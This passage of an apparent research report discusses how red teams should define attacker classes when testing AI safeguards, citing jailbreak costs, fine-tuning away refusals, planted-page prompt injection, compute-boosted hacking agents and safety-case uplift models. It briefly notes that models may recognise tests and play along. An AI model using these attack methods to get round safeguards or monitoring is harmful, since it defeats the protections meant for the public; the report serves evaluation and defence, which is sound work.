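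So the scale gives the same rating to an attack open to anyone and one open only to a handful of administrators, because it averages the scores. An attacker who lacks the required privileged access can't carry out the attack, however quick and easy it is. ENISA's sum has a similar weakness, but its "not practical" level at least lets one impossible requirement decide the result.

Some ratings are also hard to understand. One sheet describes a black-box attack but rates knowledge at 1, the level for attacks that need complete knowledge of how the model fits into the system. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA call their ratings subjective and ask readers to adjust them. They consider the time factor particularly fragile, since an attack that took a day three years ago may take less now.

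The scale doesn't separate finding an attack from repeating a known one. The jailbreak sheet's known examples include prompts that circulated publicly from 2023, and it is reasonable to rate these as taking a short time and little skill. An attack that requires finding a new wording against a well-defended model would need to be rated on another sheet.

### RAND's five kinds of attacker

Another approach considers what the attacker's organisation has the resources to do, rather than assigning points to an attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND define five categories of operation, from OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity").

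| Category | Who might run the operation | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers taking an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-level cyber organisations, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
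| OC5 | The most capable of these, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND made these categories for the theft of model weights. A thief has to get into a company's network or recruit someone inside it, so the operation's staff size and existing hacking infrastructure matter, whereas someone looking for a jailbreak needs only an account. A lone chemist with a few hundred dollars is an amateur on this scale, but could be a more dangerous user of a jailbroken model than a fairly large gang of credit card thieves.

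The budgets are still useful for checking whether a claim is realistic. If a company says that only a state could break its hosted assistant, and a red team does so for $500, the claim is wrong by at least three categories. Red teams can also use the top categories to consider other methods available to a well-funded attacker. An OC5 operation that wants unfiltered answers could steal the weights, remove the refusals and avoid the company's classifiers. The categories have little use for the downloadable version, because anyone can already get its weights.

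### What it has cost to break safeguards

The measured effort of an attack is often far lower than these scales suggest. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, tried three attacks on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its developer's own interface. The requests concerned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model refused all of them when they were worded plainly.

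| Attack | Effort | Access needed | Success rate across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak from social media, used unchanged | 15 minutes | User's message | 100% |
| A false claim to special authority | 45 minutes | User's message and system message | 99.6% |
| A false safety check placed at the start of the model's answer | 150 minutes | Both messages and the start of the answer | 99.6% |

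The attack that took the least effort worked best and needed the least access. It had already been published for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged on the new one. In ENISA's terms, the 15 minutes are almost entirely exploitation, and the original author's effort is unknown.

Struppek and colleagues describe these as attacks that low-skilled people could carry out. That is clearly true of the first attack, but the other two times come from people who break models for a living. The test included no novices, so it doesn't show that a beginner would have the same idea within 45 minutes. But once the text exists, a beginner can use it. The model also remained nearly as capable in biology, chemistry and coding after the jailbreak, so attackers don't seem to get worse answers as a result.

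FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts a price on finding a "universal jailbreak", defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The team broke known attacks down into building blocks, and a program recombined them and tested the results on four hosted models. The price is what an attacker with the same tools would have to spend.

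Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to break, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $278. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates a cost above $14,000. That figure is a lower limit set by how long the team searched, so the actual cost could be much higher.

These prices cover only finding a jailbreak, and a second user pays almost nothing to reuse it. They also wouldn't include anyone's working hours, because *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave, gives them as API credits. Gleave stresses that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The attacks didn't respond to refusals, so in this report's terms they were a large fixed attack list, assembled by machine.

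Expert hours are a better measure for well-defended models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that UK AISI's team took over seven hours to jailbreak one model, which would have been welcome news six months earlier. The team had still jailbroken every model it tried. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment, and sees no evidence yet that models resist better mainly because they are smarter.

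Seven hours is under a day, so it would score only one point for time on ENISA's table. But this team's hours aren't comparable with an ordinary user's. The team has broken many models before and uses methods that took far longer than seven hours to develop. ENISA counts the development of a new kind of attack towards the score until a date the certification body decides. Anyone reporting expert hours should likewise state whether they include preparation.

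### Eight hours of computing

Spending money can also make an attacker more capable. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much a small amount of computing power improves an AI agent at hacking exercises in which it has to find a hidden piece of text. The agent used an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the main test had 36 tasks from a competition for high school students.

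With one try per task, the agent solved 58%. Wei and colleagues then allowed 8 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, and compared five ways of using them:

- trying the same task again from the start;
- allowing more steps within each try;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- training the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the agent's way of working.

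The best result was a relative increase of more than 40% over the baseline, taking the agent from 58% to at least 81%. Rewriting the instructions after each failure helped most. None of the methods used advice from a person or a stronger model.

Part of the gain comes from having more tries, because the baseline allowed only one. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of tries and steps until the score stops improving, and that they show it has stopped. But rewriting the instructions worked better than repeating the task with the same number of tries, so a test that only repeats the task would still underestimate this attacker. None of the seven earlier evaluations in their comparison had tried rewriting, self-training or redesign.

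The study measures hacking skill, not resistance to jailbreaks. An open-weight model did the hacking, and no safety mechanism was trying to stop it, so the 40% figure doesn't mean a 40% higher chance of getting past a classifier. The result is better evidence about how to set a budget, because it shows that very little money can improve an agent enough to make a test of the unimproved version badly out of date.

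Two conditions made the improvement cheap, and they don't always hold for attacks on safeguards. The first is a clear signal of success. A hacking agent can check immediately whether it has found the hidden text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon can see whether it refused, but may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

The second is the freedom to start again. Wei and colleagues call a target "stateful" if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after several failures. The attacker then can't just repeat the task, and has to prepare elsewhere and get it right the first time. An attacker who downloads the example assistant's weights can retry without limit. The hosted service is stateful to the extent that the company notices failed attempts and suspends the account.

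This explains why the same $36 can buy very different things. Wei and colleagues distinguish computing power used while attacking a target from computing power used beforehand to improve the agent. The first must be repeated for every new target, while the second resembles ENISA's identification phase because the improved agent can attack many targets. In the study, training on just 33 successful attempts made the agent better at tasks it had not seen. Doubling the training on the same attempts made its solutions less varied, so retrying helped less.

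In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei calls computing power an imperfect but convenient way to quantify what an attacker can add. It works best for comparing attackers who use the same methods, and is a poor measure of someone who has one very good idea but spends nothing on computing.

### Whether skill still separates attackers

If a program can find jailbreaks, a class such as "low-skilled attacker" may no longer mean much. The best figures on this come from a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). For each model, the team tested 1,000 attacks its program assembled at random and 500 guided by an expert.

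| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random attacks needed no human judgement while the search ran, and they were good enough for two of the four models. If a random attack works with probability *p* and costs *c* to test, the average cost of finding the first success is *c*/*p*. An attacker needs about 16 attempts on average against Grok, where 63 in 1,000 random attacks worked, and about 56 against Gemini, where 18 in 1,000 did.

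Expert guidance reduces these to about 1.3 and 2.2 attempts, though this may save the attacker only a few hundred dollars. Skill matters less when attempts are cheap and nobody is counting them. It matters more if the company suspends an account after five suspicious messages, because an attacker who needs 56 attempts is likely to be suspended before succeeding.

Neither kind of attack worked against the two stronger models, so the figures don't show how much skill helps there. UK AISI's seven hours suggest that it helps a lot, because a team that reads refusals and changes its approach can do things that a random search can't. The attacker's tools matter too, as Google DeepMind's test with swarms of agents showed when the older Gemini models failed.

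Automation therefore moves skill from the person who carries out an attack to whoever built the tool. FAR.AI's random search ran without an expert directing it, but experts had collected more than 60 published techniques and written the program that combined them. Under ENISA's rule for such cases, evaluators may count complex software written during the identification phase either as bespoke equipment or as time and expertise, but they don't count it again in the exploitation phase.

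Suppose someone publishes a program that lets a layman find a working jailbreak for the example assistant within a day, using up a dozen accounts. On the smartcard table, identification would fall from 10 points to 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the total from 12 to 5, even though the users are no more skilled. If a red team had tested only what laymen could do without the program, its tests would no longer cover the attackers the assistant faces.

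The skill of the people who find an attack is still reasonable to record if their tools, the attacking model and the date are recorded too. But skill is a poor way to describe everyone who might use the attack afterwards. To describe them, it is more useful to record whether a working script exists, what an account costs and how soon the developer will notice.

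## Choosing attacker classes and writing the threat model

A red team can't imitate every kind of attacker. The six axes give three ways of handling the system (through its files, by running it, or both), three degrees of possession (a connection, a device or the weights), three levels of knowledge, two of adaptation, four positions and, on RAND's scale, five levels of effort. Together these make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 1,080 classes. Many are impossible, such as a static-only attacker of a hosted service, who would have no files to examine, but the rest are still far too many to test.

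### Which classes to test

One class contains another if it permits everything the other permits on every axis. An attacker who knows how the example assistant's classifiers work, adapts to refusals and has 12 accounts can do everything a newcomer with one account and a list of old jailbreaks can. The company can therefore list the attacker classes it worries about, cross out any that another contains, and test against the rest.

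The rest will usually include classes that don't contain each other. A user can't plant text in a stranger's session, and an outsider has no session of their own to steer, so the company has to test both. The same is true of a well-informed user with one account and an uninformed user with fifty, except that the company could either test them separately or invent a well-informed user with fifty accounts, who contains both. One test takes less work than two, but the invented attacker may not exist, and if the attack succeeded, the company wouldn't know whether the knowledge or the accounts made the difference.

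Starting with the strongest class makes sense because if a serious attempt fails there, weaker attackers will probably fail too. If it succeeds, the company can test weaker classes to find out how many people could do the same.

Testing with weak attackers is mainly useful when they succeed. For example, Timm and colleagues' Minimal Standard requires a model to resist known or easily discovered combinations of common jailbreak techniques in areas such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. If a model fails, its developer could have prevented the weakness with publicly described methods. A model that passes may still fail against adaptive attacks, which the first version of the standard omits because running them across so many requests and techniques would take too many resources.

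### When results come out in the wrong order

Suppose the company gives 50 forbidden requests to two red teams. The first has only the chat window and gets answers to nine. The second also has the design documents and the classifiers' scores, and gets answers to six. We should expect the second team to do at least as well as the first only if both use the best possible attacks, so this result doesn't show that knowing more makes an attacker weaker.

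The numbers record only what each team found, and with 50 requests a gap of three could be chance. The company should still credit the informed class with at least nine successes, since an informed attacker could have used the first team's attacks. (The two teams may have answered as many as 15 different requests between them, but an attacker would need both teams' budgets to match that.)

The search method alone can greatly change the result. Timm and colleagues' random and expert-guided attacks drew on the same 67 techniques, which allow over 100 million combinations, so both searches had the same best possible attack. Yet they found very different numbers of universal jailbreaks. The expert didn't seem to have found a different kind of weakness, since the two searches' success rates were almost perfectly correlated across ten pairings of model and domain.

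*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. A team that finds one jailbreak that works and stops will report a 100% failure rate. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1% for the same model.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation divide the work into five steps. The Institute raises the choice of attacker in the first step, saying it is valuable to state the threat actors and any assumptions. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how that choice affects the other steps.

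| Step | What the developer does | Where attacker classes enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Says what the safeguards must prevent | The requirement names the attackers |
| 2. Plan the safeguards | Lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards | Each attacker faces a different subset of them |
| 3. Gather evidence | Collects results from red-teaming, existing prompt sets and automated attacks | Each result covers only the class that produced it |
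| 4. Plan regular reassessment | Schedules new tests as attacks develop | New tools and published jailbreaks make weak attackers stronger |
| 5. Decide whether this is enough | Argues that the evidence and the plan meet the requirements | The classes tested must cover the attackers named in step 1 |

The first step turns a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. For example, a policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Hardly any system could meet this requirement if it didn't specify an attacker, because somebody with enough time and money might get through. If it specifies a lone user with a month and $1,000, a red team can test whether the safeguards meet it.

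For the third step, the Institute recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The principles don't cover protection against model theft, so a company worried about attackers in RAND's top categories needs a separate plan for that.

### From red-team hours to a risk threshold

Even a well-specified red-team result doesn't show whether a system is safe enough to release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely measure uplift, which is how much that content adds to what a motivated person could do using an ordinary web search.

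*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate uplift from red-team results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its hosted assistant adds less than some threshold *T* to the expected harm per year.

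The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show separately that the assistant wouldn't add much risk by helping anyone else. The argument then goes through these steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what the novice would need to ask.
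2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards).
3. The developer records how much time each red-teamer spent evading safeguards and how many requests they got answered.
4. The developer adds time for account bans and combines the results into one curve, which gives the time *E*(*r*) needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.
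5. An uplift model converts this time into expected harm, which the developer compares with *T*.

The fourth step addresses a weakness in the government tests described earlier, in which OpenAI had disabled account bans. The developer tells the red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead of a ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. Experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal for testers to use.

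The uplift model starts from the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the damage per successful attempt, *D*. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance of success for a novice who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The uplift is the second value minus the first.

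Safeguards enter the model as a delay. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected assistant and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with a protected one. The model assumes that the novice is equally far along at both points:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose ten novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and a success causes 1,000 units of damage. Each novice has a 0.5% chance of success without the assistant and a 3% chance with an unprotected one. Novices using the unprotected assistant make two requests a day, and after 60 days and 120 requests each has a 1% chance of success.

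The red team finds that evading the safeguards for 120 requests takes 40 days. In 100 days, a novice with the protected assistant therefore gets only as far as they would in 60 days with the unprotected one, so their chance of success is 1%. Expected harm per year is 10 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 50 units without the assistant, 300 with the unprotected one and 100 with the protected one. The safeguards reduce the uplift from 250 units to 50. If the threshold for uplift is 60 units, the developer could release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one.

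If the red team missed a quicker method and evasion really takes only 20 days per 120 requests, a novice can make 150 requests in 100 days. Without safeguards, those requests would have taken 75 days. If the chance of success rises in a straight line between 60 and 100 days, it is 1.75% at 75 days. The uplift is then 175 − 50 = 125 units, about twice the threshold, so the weak red-teaming would have led the developer to release an assistant that fails the developer's own test.

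Much of the safety case therefore concerns the quality of the red team. Its members must be more competent on average than individual novices and have at least the same resources and information, so in this report's terms, the red team's class must contain the novice's. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors for their skill in evading safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and excluding anyone with equity in the company. The red team has to evade the safeguards faster than novices do, but it doesn't have to find the best possible attack.

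After release, however, a novice can use jailbreaks that other people find. The developer therefore keeps testing, and the red team may search social media for jailbreaks and even buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appeared suddenly, but the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to use it.

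Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also works badly for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, since the developer couldn't react in time. The number of attempts and the damage per success come from expert judgement, and an error in either could easily affect the result more than an error in the red team's hours. Still, unlike an attack success rate alone, the model shows which assumptions a decision depends on.

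### Threat models for the example assistant

The table gives four short threat models for the example assistant's three deployments. The hosted service needs two because neither users nor outsiders have all of the other's capabilities. The hosted service has its own weights and still shows three different error messages. The budgets are invented.

| | Hosted service: user | Hosted service: outsider | Phone app: owner | Downloadable weights: expert |
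|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Forbidden answers | Another user's private data | Forbidden answers | A copy without refusals, to share online |
| Position | User | Outsider | User | User |
| Possession | 12 accounts | A web page and a practice account | The phone and all the app's files | The weights |
| Knowledge | Grey-box: knows the layers and which one blocked each message | Grey-box: knows the layers but not what the victim will ask | White-box | White-box |
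| Adaptation | After every refusal | During practice, after which the planted text stays the same | After every failure, using files and running app | After every failure, using files and running model |
| Effort | One expert, three weeks, $1,000 | One expert, one week, 300 practice queries | One expert, two weeks, an ordinary computer | One expert, one month, $5,000 of rented computing power |
| Mechanisms tested | Refusal training, both classifiers, account controls | Training to ignore planted instructions, output classifier, checks on actions | Refusal training, and classifiers that the owner may remove | Refusal training and any tamper resistance |
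| Claim | This attacker rarely gets forbidden answers | A planted page rarely leaks data | The refusals hold without the classifiers | The refusals survive a month of tampering |
| Result that would support it | The team spends its whole budget, with bans in force or counted as lost time, and gets almost nothing | Almost no leaks across many different tasks, including later sessions if the assistant has memory | The team removes the classifiers, tries jailbreaks and tampering, and the model still refuses | Every attack that removes the refusals also ruins the model |

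The first claim is the most realistic. If the team gets forbidden answers, the company can compare the hours the team spent with its threshold, fix the weakness and test again. But if the company later publishes the hosted model's weights, the first two attackers gain white-box knowledge of the model, and the earlier results no longer cover them.

The phone owner is hardly weaker than the person with the downloaded weights, because the owner can extract the weights from the app and tamper with them too. If the app and the download use the same weights, the company could test against the downloader first, then separately measure how long the app's obfuscation delays the phone owner.

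For the phone app, the company may also want to test a much weaker attacker, the casual user who leaves the classifiers on. It could run a fixed list of attacks with the classifiers on and then off, and report the difference as the classifiers' benefit for such users only.

The last claim would probably fail, since tampering broke nearly every open-weight model in the earlier tests that the defence hadn't already damaged. The company could instead argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even without refusals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. The red team would remove the refusals, and experts would then measure how much the altered model helps with dangerous tasks.

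Such an argument may also depend on what else is available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's assessment of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in 2025. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model in the comparison. But other companies' open-weight models did about as well, so releasing gpt-oss-120b added less risk than one would infer from its score alone.

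None of the four threat models covers suppliers or insiders. The company has to test those separately or state that it hasn't.

### Realistic attackers and worst cases

Researchers disagree about how closely simulated attackers should resemble real ones. Wang and colleagues at Scale argue that too much research studies attackers who don't exist. They would first ask who the attackers are, what they want, how many there are, what computing power they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can keep querying it.

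Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can send a hosted model unlimited, undisguised queries, because the provider can ban the user or patch the weakness. They also want tests to cover the whole system, including the model, monitoring, staff and users. Many harms take a long series of requests, so a provider that misses the first one may still catch the user in time. A red team should therefore also test the monitoring by trying to finish a harmful task without being detected.

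Worst-case testing, as in Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences, starts from the strongest attacker instead.

A realistic test estimates how often a particular kind of attacker would succeed against the system as people actually use it, while a worst-case test checks whether a mechanism holds against any attacker within very generous limits. If a worst-case attack succeeds 95% of the time, that doesn't mean 95% of real attackers would succeed. A mechanism that withstands a realistic team may still have a serious flaw that a better-equipped attacker could find later.

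Tests can also fall between the two. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to judge whether a red-teamer has extracted dangerous information. In the most realistic version, the red-teamer doesn't know the correct answer and is penalized heavily for submitting a wrong one, much as a real attacker would lose time by acting on it. In the middle version, wrong submissions carry no penalty. In the most cautious version, the red-teamer already knows the answer and only has to get the model to produce it. Each successive version makes the attacker's task easier, so it gives a safer estimate but is more likely to raise a false alarm.

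Zhang adds that realism depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. Five attempts per request may be realistic for one person and a hundred for another, so outsiders can't check a developer's promise of "realistic" testing unless the developer describes the attacker.

For a hosted service, the company needs both kinds of test, just as it needs both briefed and unbriefed red teams. For downloadable weights, the company should base its decision on the worst case, because it can't withdraw a release. The two sides largely agree here. Wang and colleagues say that a realistic attacker with full access to the weights can fine-tune the model and usually break its safeguards in only a few rounds. They also accept that white-box tests can help a developer make a hosted model more robust.

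Even a careful imitation of an attack differs from a real one. The testers' skill and motivation won't match the attacker's, and the model may recognise the exercise and play along, particularly if the testers make outlandish threats. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to describe these differences along with their results.

### What testers have to state about the attacker

Official guidance mostly recommends but does not require describing the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's principles are recommended best practice, and NIST published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) as a second draft for public comment. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose legal duties on developers, but Zhang reports that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency rather than prescribing particular technical measures.

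Industry guidance includes the attacker in test planning. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security guides, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) in October. The manual divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the July draft has teams use the planning phase to define objectives, choose testers with the right skills and set rules of engagement.

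Rules of engagement define what testers may do, which isn't always what an attacker could do. For example, a company might forbid its testers to bribe employees, although a real attacker could try. A team that follows the manual should therefore write a separate description of the attacker during planning. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* is more explicit and lists threat actors among the things to identify before designing attack scenarios.

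The later phases also depend on this description. According to NeuralTrust, the draft's reporting phase uses attack success rate and pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. A team can justify its choice of *k* only by referring to the threat model.

Developers' descriptions of attackers vary widely. Zhang collected them from the safety policies that 12 developers had published by April 2026. The coding company Magic describes someone with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not made such disclosures, although they can do the least about misuse after release.

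Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes would make the "effort" row of the table above much more precise. They don't replace the other rows, because two people with identical skills and budgets face different safety mechanisms if one has an account and the other has the model's weights.

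The threat model should also list subject knowledge separately from jailbreaking skill. A chemist who has never jailbroken a model and a jailbreaker who knows no chemistry are both limited, and neither has all of the other's abilities. Once the jailbreaker posts a working prompt, the chemist has both abilities.

A threat model should also list the attackers and attacks it leaves out. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, names a black-box adversary and excludes poisoned training data, prompt injection, compromised tools and suppliers, images and other media, and agents that work independently for long periods. A company that gets a good result from FUSE can see from this list that it still needs to test its assistant against outsiders and suppliers.
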